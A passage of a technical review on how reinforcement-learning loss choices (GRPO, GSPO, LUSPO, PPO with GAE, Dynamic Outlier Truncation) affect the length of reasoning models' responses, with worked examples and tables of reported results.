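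Their own method, balanced aggregation, averages over tokens separately for the correct and the wrong responses, then weights each average by the number of responses in it. The next table gives each response's share of the total weight in the example, ignoring sign.

| Averaging rule | Correct, 200 tokens | Correct, 800 tokens | Wrong, 400 tokens | Wrong, 1,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each response | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
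| Over all tokens | 7% | 27% | 13% | 53% |
| Balanced | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

The balanced rule gives correct and wrong tokens half the weight each, and tokens within each group count equally. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same imbalance and corrects it by standardising the advantages over all tokens instead of over responses. In this example, that gives the same shares as balanced aggregation.

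Within a single group, Dr. GRPO gives the same relative weights as averaging over all tokens. Liu and colleagues call this update unbiased, while Huang and colleagues call it biased. Both can be right because they refer to different properties. Without length division, subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected update unchanged. The constant is usually the average reward per response, which is 0.5 here. The average reward per token is 1/3, because a third of the tokens belong to correct responses. Subtracting 1/3 instead gives every correct token +2/3 and every wrong token −1/3, which removes the imbalance because the totals for correct and wrong tokens are then both about 667 in size.

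Balancing the two sides changes how much the update varies from one group to the next but leaves its average direction almost unchanged. Sign-length coupling is therefore better understood as a source of instability than as a lasting bias toward longer or shorter responses.

The training curves only partly support this. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the loss stayed far above zero with token averaging and close to zero with the other two rules, which they take as confirmation of the bias. A positive loss does confirm that wrong responses are longer, but it is weak evidence about whether the update does any harm. In the example, token averaging gives a loss of (2,000 − 1,000)/3,000, or 0.33, before the model has learned anything, while the other two rules give a loss of zero.

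Accuracy is a better test. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps on each of two sets of math problems, changing only the averaging rule. On the smaller set, Qwen3-1.7B's average score over six benchmarks changed as follows:

| Averaging rule | Best score during training | Score at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Within each response | 49.5% | 44.8% |
| Over all tokens | 48.8% | 43.6% |
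| Balanced | 49.3% | 47.0% |

The best scores are close together, and the main difference is how much accuracy the model lost after reaching them. Across the benchmarks, the model generally lost the most with token averaging, as we would expect if the imbalance makes training less stable.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, token averaging reached higher peaks than averaging within each response, the reverse of the result with Qwen3-1.7B. Huang and colleagues attribute the reversal to response length. In their account, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses varied more in length, so averaging within each response did more harm by giving tokens in long responses less weight. Qwen3-1.7B had a wider length gap between correct and wrong responses, so the imbalance that token averaging creates between them did more harm.

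*Part I* (2025), a comparison of common reinforcement-learning techniques, reports a similar split with Qwen3-8B. Token averaging worked better on the base model, especially with hard problems, while averaging within each response worked better in most settings on the instruction-tuned version. The two studies agree, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also a base model and Qwen3-1.7B is not. Which rule gives better accuracy depends on the model, and developers who switch rules to improve accuracy may change response length without intending to.

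### GSPO and the collapse to short responses

The examples so far leave out clipping. GSPO, the relative of GRPO that computes one probability ratio per response, shows how much difference it can make. The ratio is

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/L_i}$$

This is the geometric mean of the ratios of the individual tokens. The GSPO objective averages $\min[s_iA_i,\operatorname{clip}(s_i)A_i]$ over the responses in a group. It contains no visible division by length, but the exponent $1/L_i$ has the same effect, because

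$$\nabla s_i=\frac{s_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

Before any clipping, each token therefore has the same weight as in GRPO with length normalisation.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that clipping upsets the balance between short correct answers and long wrong ones. Clipping removes many more tokens in GSPO than in GRPO, because it removes whole responses rather than individual tokens. The limits in these experiments were also uneven. A correct response was removed once its ratio rose above 1.0025, and a wrong one once its ratio fell below 0.998. If the ratios move at similar speeds in both directions, wrong responses reach their limit sooner. Each batch provided eight updates, so there was time for this to happen.

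Suppose both wrong responses in the worked example have dropped out. Each token of the 200-token correct response still gets +0.005, and each token of the 800-token one gets +0.00125. The loss no longer favours long wrong answers, so it only pushes towards shorter responses.

Under otherwise identical settings, GRPO lengthened the responses of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, while GSPO shortened them sharply. The paper does not report how many correct and wrong responses the clipping removed, so the comparison shows that the choice of loss affects response length but does not confirm the proposed mechanism. GRPO and GSPO also differ in how they weight the tokens that remain after clipping.

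The proposed correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the $1/L_i$. Because LUSPO and GSPO differ only in this factor, comparing them isolates the effect of dividing by length better than comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO. LUSPO prevented the collapse in the vision model. In two text-only models, responses grew under both methods but faster under LUSPO. The final average lengths on validation problems were:

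| Model | GSPO, tokens | LUSPO, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 |

With the division removed, responses were 51% longer for the first model and 63% longer for the second. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was also higher, at 14.7% instead of 11.8% for the first model and 83.6% instead of 76.7% for the second, but this doesn't show that the extra length caused the improvement.

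Removing the division by response length therefore had opposite effects in two studies. Responses were shorter under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO, but longer under LUSPO than under GSPO. Both results are consistent with the worked example, because the division shortens correct answers and lengthens wrong ones, and the overall change depends on which effect is larger. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* proposes that clipping in GSPO removes more of the wrong answers than of the correct ones, which would make the shortening effect larger.

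The multiplication also gives more weight to problems with long responses. These tend to be harder problems, on which extra reasoning is more likely to earn reward, so the added weight may partly explain why LUSPO's responses are longer.

The training problems also mattered, because adding text-only mathematics reversed the collapse in response length under GSPO without changing the loss. Even when the loss strongly favoured short answers, the reward for solving harder problems, or the model's natural response to them, could determine whether responses grew or shrank. The collapse reduced accuracy only slightly. Over six visual benchmarks, the model trained with GSPO averaged 43.6%, compared with 44.0% for GRPO and 45.6% for LUSPO.

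By contrast, *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes the bias's impact in GRPO as "not very significant", because the contributions of correct and wrong responses are generally balanced. This agrees with the worked example about average length. It is also consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that wrong answers grew much longer under GRPO, since wrong answers can grow considerably while the average changes little.

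### Which way the bias points as accuracy rises

Length normalisation favours short correct answers and long wrong ones, so it seems likely to lengthen responses while a model is mostly wrong and shorten them once the model is mostly right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* predicts this pattern. *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (Xiao, Gan and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that on hard problems the bias lengthens responses until the model gets most of its attempts right.

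Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of problem difficulty by training a version of Qwen2.5-VL on different parts of Geometry 3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They called a problem easy if the model solved it in at least 75% of eight attempts, and hard if it solved it in at most 25%. Training only on hard problems made responses much longer and improved accuracy only slightly, while training only on easy problems made responses shorter and improved accuracy.

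The results match the prediction, but Xiao and colleagues varied the problems, not the loss. The reward could produce the same pattern, since it can favour longer attempts where good starts are rare and shorter ones where good starts are common. Repeating the experiment without the length division would distinguish between these explanations.

The prediction also leaves out how GRPO computes advantages, which always add up to zero within a mixed group. With 4 of 16 responses correct, the advantages of the correct responses add up to about 6.9 and those of the wrong responses to about -6.9. The totals are the same with 12 of 16 correct, so having more wrong responses in a group doesn't give them more total weight.

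We can work out what remains from the rule that a feature's average changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the advantage. The advantage per token, $A_i/L_i$, takes the place of the ordinary advantage here. For the correct responses and the wrong ones separately, let

$$S=\operatorname{mean}(L)\times\operatorname{mean}(1/L)-1$$

This is zero if all the responses on that side have the same length, and it increases as their lengths become more varied. If the proportion of correct responses stays fixed, as it roughly does on a plateau, length normalisation changes the average length at a rate proportional to

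$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(S_--S_+)$$

where $S_-$ is for wrong responses and $S_+$ for correct ones. The number of correct responses, $k$, affects only how fast the average changes. The direction depends on whether wrong or correct responses vary more in length, relative to their own averages.

In the worked example, the longer correct response is four times as long as the shorter one, and the same is true of the wrong responses, so $S$ is 0.56 for both and the two effects cancel. If both correct responses instead have 1,000 tokens and the wrong ones have 250 and 1,750, the correct and wrong responses have the same average length, but $S_+$ is zero and $S_-$ is about 1.29. The update strongly discourages the 250-token wrong answer and barely affects the 1,750-token one, so average length rises. Average length would fall if the correct answers varied in length and the wrong ones did not.

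A token limit can reduce $S_-$ late in training. If most of the remaining wrong answers reach the limit, they have about the same length, and averaging the loss over tokens does little to lengthen responses further. Early in training, when some wrong answers are quick guesses and others are long attempts, the same averaging could lengthen responses considerably.

When rewards are not simply right or wrong, they can determine whether the bias favours shorter or longer outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which describes a model that finds many objects in crowded images, reports that short outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage at the start of training. Length normalisation gave these outputs the most weight per token, and the model moved towards listing fewer objects. Dividing the loss by a constant instead of by the output's length removes this pressure.

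Rising accuracy changes the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately. When 15 of 16 responses are correct, the wrong one has an advantage of −3.87 and each correct one has an advantage of +0.26. If correct and wrong responses vary equally in length over many such groups, wrong responses lengthen 15 times as fast as correct ones shorten. The average length stays the same because only one in 16 responses is wrong. A model near its accuracy ceiling can therefore write increasingly long wrong responses while its average length hardly changes, unless the lengthening spreads to its correct responses.

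## Do unsolved problems push responses to grow?

When accuracy levels off, many of the remaining wrong answers come from problems that the model can't solve at all. Fatemi and colleagues argue that training on such problems makes responses longer, even if the extra length never produces a correct answer. Their main argument concerns PPO, which compares each response with a value model's prediction. A response can therefore score worse than expected even when every other attempt at the problem also failed. GRPO, by contrast, gets no reward signal from a group in which every response fails.

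### How PPO spreads the final reward over tokens

Let $V_t$ be the value model's prediction of the final reward just before token $t$, counting from zero, and let $T$ be the number of tokens in the response. The reward $r$ arrives only at the last token. Each token then changes the prediction by

$$\delta_t=V_{t+1}-V_t\ \text{ for } t<T-1,\qquad \delta_{T-1}=r-V_{T-1}$$

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way of computing advantages in PPO, adds up these changes from token $t$ onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

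$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots+\lambda^{T-1-t}\,\delta_{T-1}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the sum reduces to $r-V_t$, so the final reward counts in full for every token. With a smaller $\lambda$, the advantage depends more on the value model's predictions for the next few tokens. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes GAE as a way to reduce variance, so the advantages depend less on the luck of individual samples. In exchange, errors in the value model's predictions have more effect.

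Fatemi and colleagues used $\lambda=0.95$, as did *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), another study that trained reasoning models with PPO. If the value model predicts 0 throughout and a wrong answer earns −0.5, the last token has an advantage of −0.5, the token 10 places earlier has −0.30, and the token 100 places earlier has −0.003. In a response of several thousand tokens, nearly all the penalty falls on the last hundred.

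### The theorem and the four-problem experiment

Fatemi and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of each response. If $\lambda$ is below 1 and the response is long, they show that the average loss is proportional to

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

plus an error term, where $R=r-V_{T-1}$ is the final reward minus the last prediction. The last token contributes $R$ to the total advantage, the one before it $\lambda R$, and so on, which adds up to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, or $20R$ for $\lambda=0.95$. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the formula.

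For a wrong answer with $R=-0.5$, the loss is about 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. For a correct answer, $R$ is positive and the loss is negative, so it is lowest when the response is short. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long responses when the answer is wrong and short ones when it is right. With $\lambda=1$, the main term is $-R$, which doesn't depend on length, but errors in the value model's predictions can add up over the whole response.

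Fatemi and colleagues tested the argument by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four problems from OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad-level questions. They chose problems that the model never solved, even with extensive sampling. A boxed wrong answer earned −0.5 and a response without a boxed answer earned −1. Responses were limited to 20,000 tokens. During training, the reward stayed at −0.5 while responses grew longer and the loss fell. They call this direct evidence that minimising the loss is the main cause of the growth.

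Every response in this experiment earned the same reward, so long responses can't have spread by being correct more often. The problems also stayed the same, so a shift towards harder ones can't explain the growth in length. The remaining possible explanations are the loss and random drift. The experiment covers one small model and four problems, and more runs with different random seeds would help rule out drift.

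### Does a smaller loss favour longer text?

The correlation between length and loss doesn't show whether unsolved problems push responses to grow, because averaging over more tokens would produce it whatever made the responses longer. For example, if a wrong response of 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.01, adding 1,000 filler tokens with zero advantage halves the loss to 0.005, even though nothing in the update encourages filler.

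The program calculates the loss after the model has written the response, so $T$ is already fixed. The update can lower the loss only by changing the probabilities of tokens in those responses. It doesn't compare a 1,000-token response with a 10,000-token one and move towards whichever has the smaller loss. Unlike in ordinary supervised training, a falling loss curve in PPO doesn't show that the optimiser is getting closer to a fixed goal, because PPO computes a new loss for each new batch of responses.

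The value model adds a further complication. Regrouping the terms of the GAE sum gives an exact formula for the total advantage of a response:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat A_t=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\lambda^k\,(r-V_k)$$

This strengthens the theorem in one respect. The error term that Fatemi and colleagues derive doesn't shrink as responses get longer, so at 10,000 tokens it could be much larger than the main term. Under the exact formula, the average loss does shrink in proportion to $1/T$, as long as the early predictions stay about the same.

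But under the formula, the loss can also fall because the value model's predictions improve. A new value model predicts roughly zero, and its predictions gradually approach −0.5, the reward for these problems. If every response stayed at 10,000 tokens while the predictions moved from 0 to −0.4, the loss would drop from 0.001 to 0.0002. Some of the fall in the experiment may therefore be unrelated to length.

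There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that failure alone pushes responses to grow. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) interprets PPO's updates as approximate steps in the direction that increases expected reward. If every response to a problem earns −0.5, the expected reward is −0.5 at any length, so no direction increases it. A systematic push towards longer responses would have to come from the approximation, for example errors in the value model or dividing each response's loss by its length.

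### Punishing the decision to stop

Fatemi and colleagues make a separate argument about the gradient. A response finishes when the model produces an end token. If the response has a negative advantage, the update makes all its tokens less likely, including the end token, so the model becomes more likely to continue past that point. If the advantage is positive, the update makes stopping there more likely. They prove this for GRPO by holding the earlier tokens fixed and changing only the probability of the end token.

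The proof is sound for a single response, but it leaves out the responses that continued. Suppose a model has reached a wrong answer and has a 20% chance of stopping. If it continues, it writes another 1,000 tokens and is still wrong. Both choices lead to the same reward. If the update also gives them the same advantage and the same weight, the penalties on the end token and on continuing cancel out on average, and the chance of stopping stays at 20%. The update lengthens responses only if it penalises continuing less than stopping.

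PPO with $\lambda$ below 1 can do that. If the value model still predicts 0, stopping has an advantage of −0.5, while continuing has an advantage of almost zero because the bad result is 1,000 tokens away and $0.95^{1000}$ is negligible. If an update multiplied the probability of each choice by $\exp(0.1\hat A)$ and then renormalized, the chance of stopping would fall from 20% to 19.2%. With $\lambda=1$, both choices would have an advantage of −0.5 and the chance would stay at 20%.

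Fatemi and colleagues may well be right that PPO lengthens failed responses, but this happens because the language model learns to postpone a bad ending that the value model didn't predict, not because of the size of the loss. The pressure to lengthen responses should disappear once the value model correctly predicts −0.5, since stopping is then no worse than predicted.

Fatemi and colleagues think the value model's predictions never reach the true reward, because a penalty on changing the model too quickly holds them between zero and that reward. But a penalty that ties each version to the previous one would slow the approach without stopping it. The pressure to keep writing should therefore weaken when training repeats four problems for many steps. It could last longer in ordinary training, where the value model must predict rewards for thousands of problems. If an unsolvable problem resembles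 ones that the language model usually solves, the prediction may be too high each time the problem comes up. With a prediction of +0.5, stopping on a wrong answer would have an advantage of −1, twice as negative as in the example. Rising accuracy on similar problems could then increase the pressure to keep writing on the problems that are still unsolved.

Researchers could test this by training on the same unsolvable problems but replacing the value model with a fixed prediction. If the prediction is 0, responses should grow. If it is −1, a reward of −0.5 would be better than expected, so responses should shrink even though every answer is still wrong.

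### Other evidence about endings

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025), which trains models from example responses without an answer checker, shows that the reward for the end token can strongly affect length. In an early version, almost every token received a reward of zero or more, the end token received no distinctive reward, and length grew out of control. The growth stopped when the researchers calculated one reward for the whole response and assigned it to the end token. In the early version, longer responses did receive more reward because added tokens almost never lowered the total, so the cause differs from the one in the four-problem experiment.

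*Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, compares two format rewards. Under the first, responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, and the added length was irrelevant text after the answer. The second also required the response to end immediately after its final closing tag, which prevented the growth. The reward for correct answers had evidently done little on its own to teach the model when to stop.

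*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a similar, older precaution called the "EOS trick", after the end-of-sequence token, which gives a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that never ends. Fatemi and colleagues' reward scheme has a comparable effect, because a response that runs out of tokens before boxing an answer earns −1 instead of −0.5. In the four-problem experiment, this would have discouraged responses from growing all the way to the token limit.

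Failed answers don't always lead to longer responses. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, PPO with the same $\lambda$ produced longer, more detailed reasoning in some settings, but in others it did so only when the researchers added a reward for length. They suspect that the KL penalty, which accumulates over a long response, limited the growth.

### The same problems under GRPO

The PPO theorem can't explain growth under GRPO, including R1-Zero's. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four OlympiadBench problems. Reward and policy loss both stayed at zero, and responses quickly fell to fewer than 80 tokens. Their chart's caption refers to the minimum response length, so typical responses may have shrunk less.

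They suggest that short responses incur a smaller KL penalty. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, which averages the penalty over each response's tokens. Also, the policy and the reference model are identical at the start of the run, so the penalty has no gradient and the model shouldn't change. Something else must have started the collapse. One possibility is Adam, the optimiser they used, which rescales gradients by their recent size and can turn tiny numerical errors into full-sized steps.

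GRPO does get a training signal from problems that the model solves very occasionally. If each response has a 2% chance of being correct, about 28% of groups of 16 will contain at least one correct response. Even then, a large number of failures doesn't by itself push length upward, because the advantages in each group add up to zero.

### A second phase on problems the model can sometimes solve

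Fatemi and colleagues propose training in two phases. The first uses hard problems to improve the model's reasoning, and they expect responses to grow during it. In their account, the loss lengthens responses before any gain in accuracy. Some of the longer attempts may then happen to be correct, and the reward reinforces them. The second phase uses problems that the model solves at least occasionally, to shorten its responses.

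They first tested whether such problems shorten responses. They trained on three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, which the original model solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time on average. With both PPO and GRPO, responses became shorter as accuracy rose. This happened even on the hardest set, where the model initially failed 84% of the time, so a high failure rate isn't enough to keep responses growing.

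For the main experiment, they treated DeepSeek's distilled models as having already completed the first phase and trained them with PPO for fewer than 60 steps on eight hard problems from MATH. The results on four benchmarks, including the science and engineering part of the multiple-choice test MMLU, were as follows.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
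|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | MATH500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| 1.5B | AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| 1.5B | MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |
| 7B | MATH500 | 92.9% | 90.3% | 3,718 | 2,041 |
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 51.7% | 10,510 | 6,632 |
| 7B | AMC 2023 | 89.4% | 88.1% | 5,674 | 3,220 |
| 7B | MMLU-STEM | 50.7% | 58.1% | 1,093 | 701 |

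Across the benchmarks, responses became 54% shorter on average for the smaller model and 40% shorter for the larger one. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 57.0% to 58.4% for the smaller model and from 71.6% to 72.1% for the larger, but the whole gain came from MMLU-STEM, and accuracy fell on every mathematics benchmark. The drops on AIME amount to two or three answers out of 120, which could easily be chance. The drops on MATH500 are less likely to be chance, because each score comes from 2,000 responses. Fatemi and colleagues chose which saved versions of the models to report, looking for ones that gave short responses with reasonable accuracy.

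The retrained model, which gave shorter responses, was more reliable than the original when always choosing the most probable next token. On MATH500, the original 1.5B model's accuracy fell from about 84% with random sampling to 70% without it, while the retrained model scored 81% both ways.

These results show that much of the length was unnecessary, but they don't confirm the PPO theorem. Correct responses tend to be shorter than wrong ones, so the reward alone could have shortened the responses. The distilled models had also learned their long responses by imitating R1, so the experiment doesn't show that a second phase reverses growth caused by unsolved problems. *From Prolixity to Precision*, an article by Wand AI, the company behind the research, calls the second phase "essential" because a model may otherwise stay verbose. But responses in the long *JustRL* run became several thousand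 tokens shorter without a separate phase.

GRPO was less dependable in the second phase. When the model was trained on eight MATH problems, response length fell during the first half of training while accuracy held steady or improved. Both then fluctuated. Once the model solved every problem every time, the groups no longer provided a reward signal.

Developers may not need a separate phase if they keep easier problems in the training set. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, point out that standard RLVR systems filter out easy problems, leaving mostly problems that need long reasoning. They keep some easy problems so that the model still earns reward for short solutions while it works on hard problems.

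## Why do answers to already solved problems get longer?

Responses get longer even on problems that the model already solves every time, which *Anti-Length Shift* calls "length shift". Failed attempts therefore can't explain all of the growth in response length. The paper's experiments are the clearest evidence that length can increase as a side effect.

### Growth without a difference in reward

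The researchers selected problems for which every sampled response was correct at the start of training. Their objective had no KL penalty, so groups of all-correct responses produced no gradient under GRPO. Average response length still rose on both training and test problems.

Test problems are better evidence than training problems. A training problem that the model solves 98% of the time will produce 32 correct responses out of 32 only about half the time, so some of the "solved" problems probably still supplied a training signal in later steps. Test problems are never used in the update, so if the answers to them get longer, the cause must be training on other problems.

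Selecting problems with perfect scores could also make the starting length look too short, since wrong responses tend to be longer. But if the model fails 2% of the time and its wrong responses are four times as long as its correct ones, this selection effect would cause a single rise of only 6% in the average length, not a steady increase.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, produced the same growth in answer length from the same starting model. It uses no rewards or advantages, so neither can be necessary for the effect. The comparison is less informative if the worked examples included long answers to easy problems, because the model could have copied their length.

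### How a habit could spread from hard problems

*Anti-Length Shift* attributes the added length to habits learned on hard problems. On these problems, a response that hesitates or goes back over its working may recover from a mistake, so the reward makes words such as "wait" and "however" more likely. These words also become more likely on easy problems, because the same parameters produce those responses. Each one tends to start a new passage of reasoning, even when the model already has the answer. The longer response is still correct, so the reward on easy problems never makes these words less likely.

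The last layer of the model gives a simple picture of the second step. It computes a score for each possible next token $v$ as $w_v\cdot h$, where $h$ is a list of numbers representing the text so far and $w_v$ is a list of weights for that token. If the model writes $v$ in a response with advantage $A$, a gradient step on $w_v$ changes the token's score in another context $h'$ by

$$\Delta z(v)=\eta A\,\big(1-\pi(v\mid h)\big)\,h\cdot h'$$

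where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The product $h\cdot h'$ is large when the model represents the two contexts similarly. The end of a calculation may look much the same to the model in an easy problem as in a hard one, so making "wait" more likely in one would make it more likely in the other.

Small changes in these probabilities can change length a lot. If the model has an 80% chance of starting another passage after each one, it writes five passages on average. At 85%, it writes about 6.7, or a third more.

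To test the explanation, the researchers counted reasoning words during reinforcement learning. The count rose with response length both on test problems the model always solved and on those it solved less than 60% of the time, and it rose more on the harder ones. This fits the explanation but is only a correlation. The word list also includes "all", "some", "let", "so" and "then", which appear in almost any mathematical solution, so the count would rise with length even if expressions of hesitation were no more frequent than before.

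The habit of writing longer answers could also come from the loss, which in these experiments averages over each response's tokens. This averaging can lengthen wrong answers whether or not the extra reasoning helps, and that growth would spread to solved problems through the same shared weights. Longer answers to solved problems can therefore be a side effect, whether the reward or the loss caused the original change on other problems.

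*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes another cause. During GRPO training of Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy rose, but so did redundant checking and the number of times each response repeated its final answer after first reaching it. The paper attributes the added repetition and checking to the single advantage that GRPO gives the whole response, including any checks after the answer.

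The covariance rule implies, though, that these checks spread only if they are more common in correct responses than in wrong ones. That is plausible, since a response that never settles on an answer has no answer to repeat. This explanation applies only to groups with both correct and wrong responses, so it can explain how the checking starts but not why it appears on solved problems.

Bounhar and colleagues suggest a more general reason for long responses. On average, each additional token can only reduce the model's uncertainty about its final answer, so they argue that a model can use extra text to become more certain. But the model is rewarded for being correct, and it can be certain of a wrong answer. The argument is least convincing for solved problems, where almost no uncertainty remains.

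### Training on one kind of problem at a time

If hard problems cause the growth, training on problems of different difficulty should affect style differently. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports an experiment that varied difficulty in this way, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The researchers divided the MATH training problems into easy (solved by the model in all eight attempts), medium (solved in some) and hard (solved in none), and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. To see what each copy had learned, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features.

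Training on easy problems strengthened features associated with direct calculation and made responses shorter. Training on medium problems strengthened features associated with verification and drawing conclusions. Training on hard problems often weakened reasoning features and strengthened filler words and other surface patterns. Models therefore seem more likely to learn to check their work from problems they solve some of the time than from those they almost never solve. This is consistent with *Anti-Length Shift* because its "hard" category includes any problem with a success rate below 60%.

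The same researchers also trained the model on one problem at a time. In one run, the model earned the reward on a hard geometry problem by answering "40" with no reasoning. Over 58 steps, average response length fell from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Because the model trained on only one problem, the drop in accuracy on other problems must have come through the shared weights. The experiment shows that a habit learned on one problem can spread to others, although in this case the habit was writing shorter answers.

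A habit learned on one problem does not always carry over to others. One model came to write gibberish on the sail problem but not in its test responses, presumably because it represented that problem differently enough from the others.

Bounhar and colleagues tried to keep responses short by including easy problems in training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on a set with extra moderately easy problems, leaving out only those that the model always solved. After 1,050 steps, average response length over six benchmarks had fallen from 11,491 tokens to 6,270, with no length penalty. But they did not do a comparison run without the extra easy problems, and the 16,384-token limit, which cut off more than 15% of responses at the start of training, may have caused much of the reduction.

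In their results, accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, stayed at 89%, but responses grew by 19%, from 1,792 tokens to 2,124. On the much harder AIME 2025, responses became half as long. Average length can therefore fall even when responses to the easiest problems get longer.

### Dynamic Outlier Truncation

*Anti-Length Shift* also tests a remedy, Dynamic Outlier Truncation (DOT), which acts only on groups in which every response is correct. For each of these groups, the training program computes a cutoff

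$$T=\lfloor\mu_L+3\sigma_L\rfloor$$

where $\mu_L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of the response lengths, and the brackets mean rounding down. If a response exceeds the cutoff by at least 32 tokens, the program cuts it off there and scores it again. A response that loses its final answer now earns 0.

For example, suppose a group has 32 correct responses, 31 of 1,000 tokens and one of 5,000. The mean length is 1,125 tokens and the standard deviation is about 696, so the program cuts the long response at about 3,200 tokens. Every advantage was zero before the cut, but the long response now counts as wrong and gets −5.57, while each of the others gets +0.18. The update therefore discourages all the remaining text of the long response. The other responses' positive advantages largely offset this where its opening resembles theirs, but not in passages that only the long response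 contains.

DOT needs groups of at least 11 responses, and these experiments used 32. In a group of $G$ responses, no length can be more than $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations above the mean. With eight responses, the maximum is 2.65, which is too low for DOT to ever cut anything.

DOT cut fewer than 0.5% of responses during training. But if each affected group has one cut response, even 0.5% is enough to give 16% of groups a training signal they would otherwise lack. DOT works much like a length penalty that applies only to extreme cases, although the reward has no explicit length term. Training collapsed when the cutoff was one or two standard deviations instead of three.

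Even at three standard deviations, entropy fell quickly, and the model's choice of reasoning words became nearly deterministic. The researchers therefore added a KL penalty on the small set of tokens whose probabilities were changing most sharply. Without this penalty, AIME 2024 accuracy was 4.3 percentage points lower and responses were longer.

### Separating DOT from the token limit

In the main result, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30.0% to 43.1% after training with DOT, and the model used only 21.6% as many tokens. But this run also limited training responses to 4,000 tokens, while the original model averaged more than 15,000 on AIME. A second version used a limit of 8,000, and the researchers removed parts of the method from this version one at a time.

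| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AMC accuracy | AMC tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 15,498 | 64.1% | 10,316 |
| 8,000 limit, no DOT | 51.5% | 6,879 | 81.3% | 4,851 |
| 8,000 limit, DOT | 52.2% | 5,151 | 80.6% | 3,140 |
| 8,000 limit, cutoff on all groups | 47.8% | 5,071 | 79.7% | 3,014 |
| 4,000 limit, DOT | 43.1% | 3,342 | 77.5% | 2,281 |

Training without DOT produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy and 83% of the reduction in AIME tokens. Adding DOT then made responses another 25% shorter on AIME and 35% shorter on AMC, with accuracy almost unchanged. No run used the 4,000-token limit without DOT, so we can't divide the headline result between DOT and the rest of the training in the same way. Lowering the limit from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens reduced the model's AIME score by nine points.

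Applying the cutoff to every group saved almost no further tokens and lowered AIME accuracy by more than four points. Long responses to unsolved problems evidently contained some useful reasoning, unlike most of the outliers on solved problems.

The comparison with and without DOT is also better evidence for shared habits than the word counts. DOT directly discourages length only on problems the model has solved, yet responses became shorter on AIME, where the model still fails about half the time. Length on solved and unsolved problems therefore has a common cause in the weights. The comparison doesn't show that hard problems started the growth, because responses on these benchmarks became shorter even without DOT.

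The change also extended beyond mathematics. The model trained with DOT and the 8,000-token limit was trained only on mathematics problems, but its average response on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of everyday requests, fell from 9,493 tokens to 2,812. The token limit probably contributed to this drop too.

### A length direction in the weights

Such broad effects would be easier to understand if a few directions of change in the model's parameters controlled length. The Mistral team looked for these directions in a 24-billion-parameter model that they had trained with reinforcement learning alone. As *Magistral* describes, they compared the weights of the versions saved during the run and used principal component analysis to find the two directions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, in which the versions differed most. They then made new models by moving the final weights $w^*$ along these directions:

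$$w(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=w^*+\alpha_1c_1+\alpha_2c_2$$

Each new model answered the same 512 problems 16 times. Moving along one direction made responses longer and raised the average reward, until responses became long enough to incur the length penalty and reach the token limit. For average lengths between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, reward rose with the logarithm of length, so going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens raised the reward about as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000.

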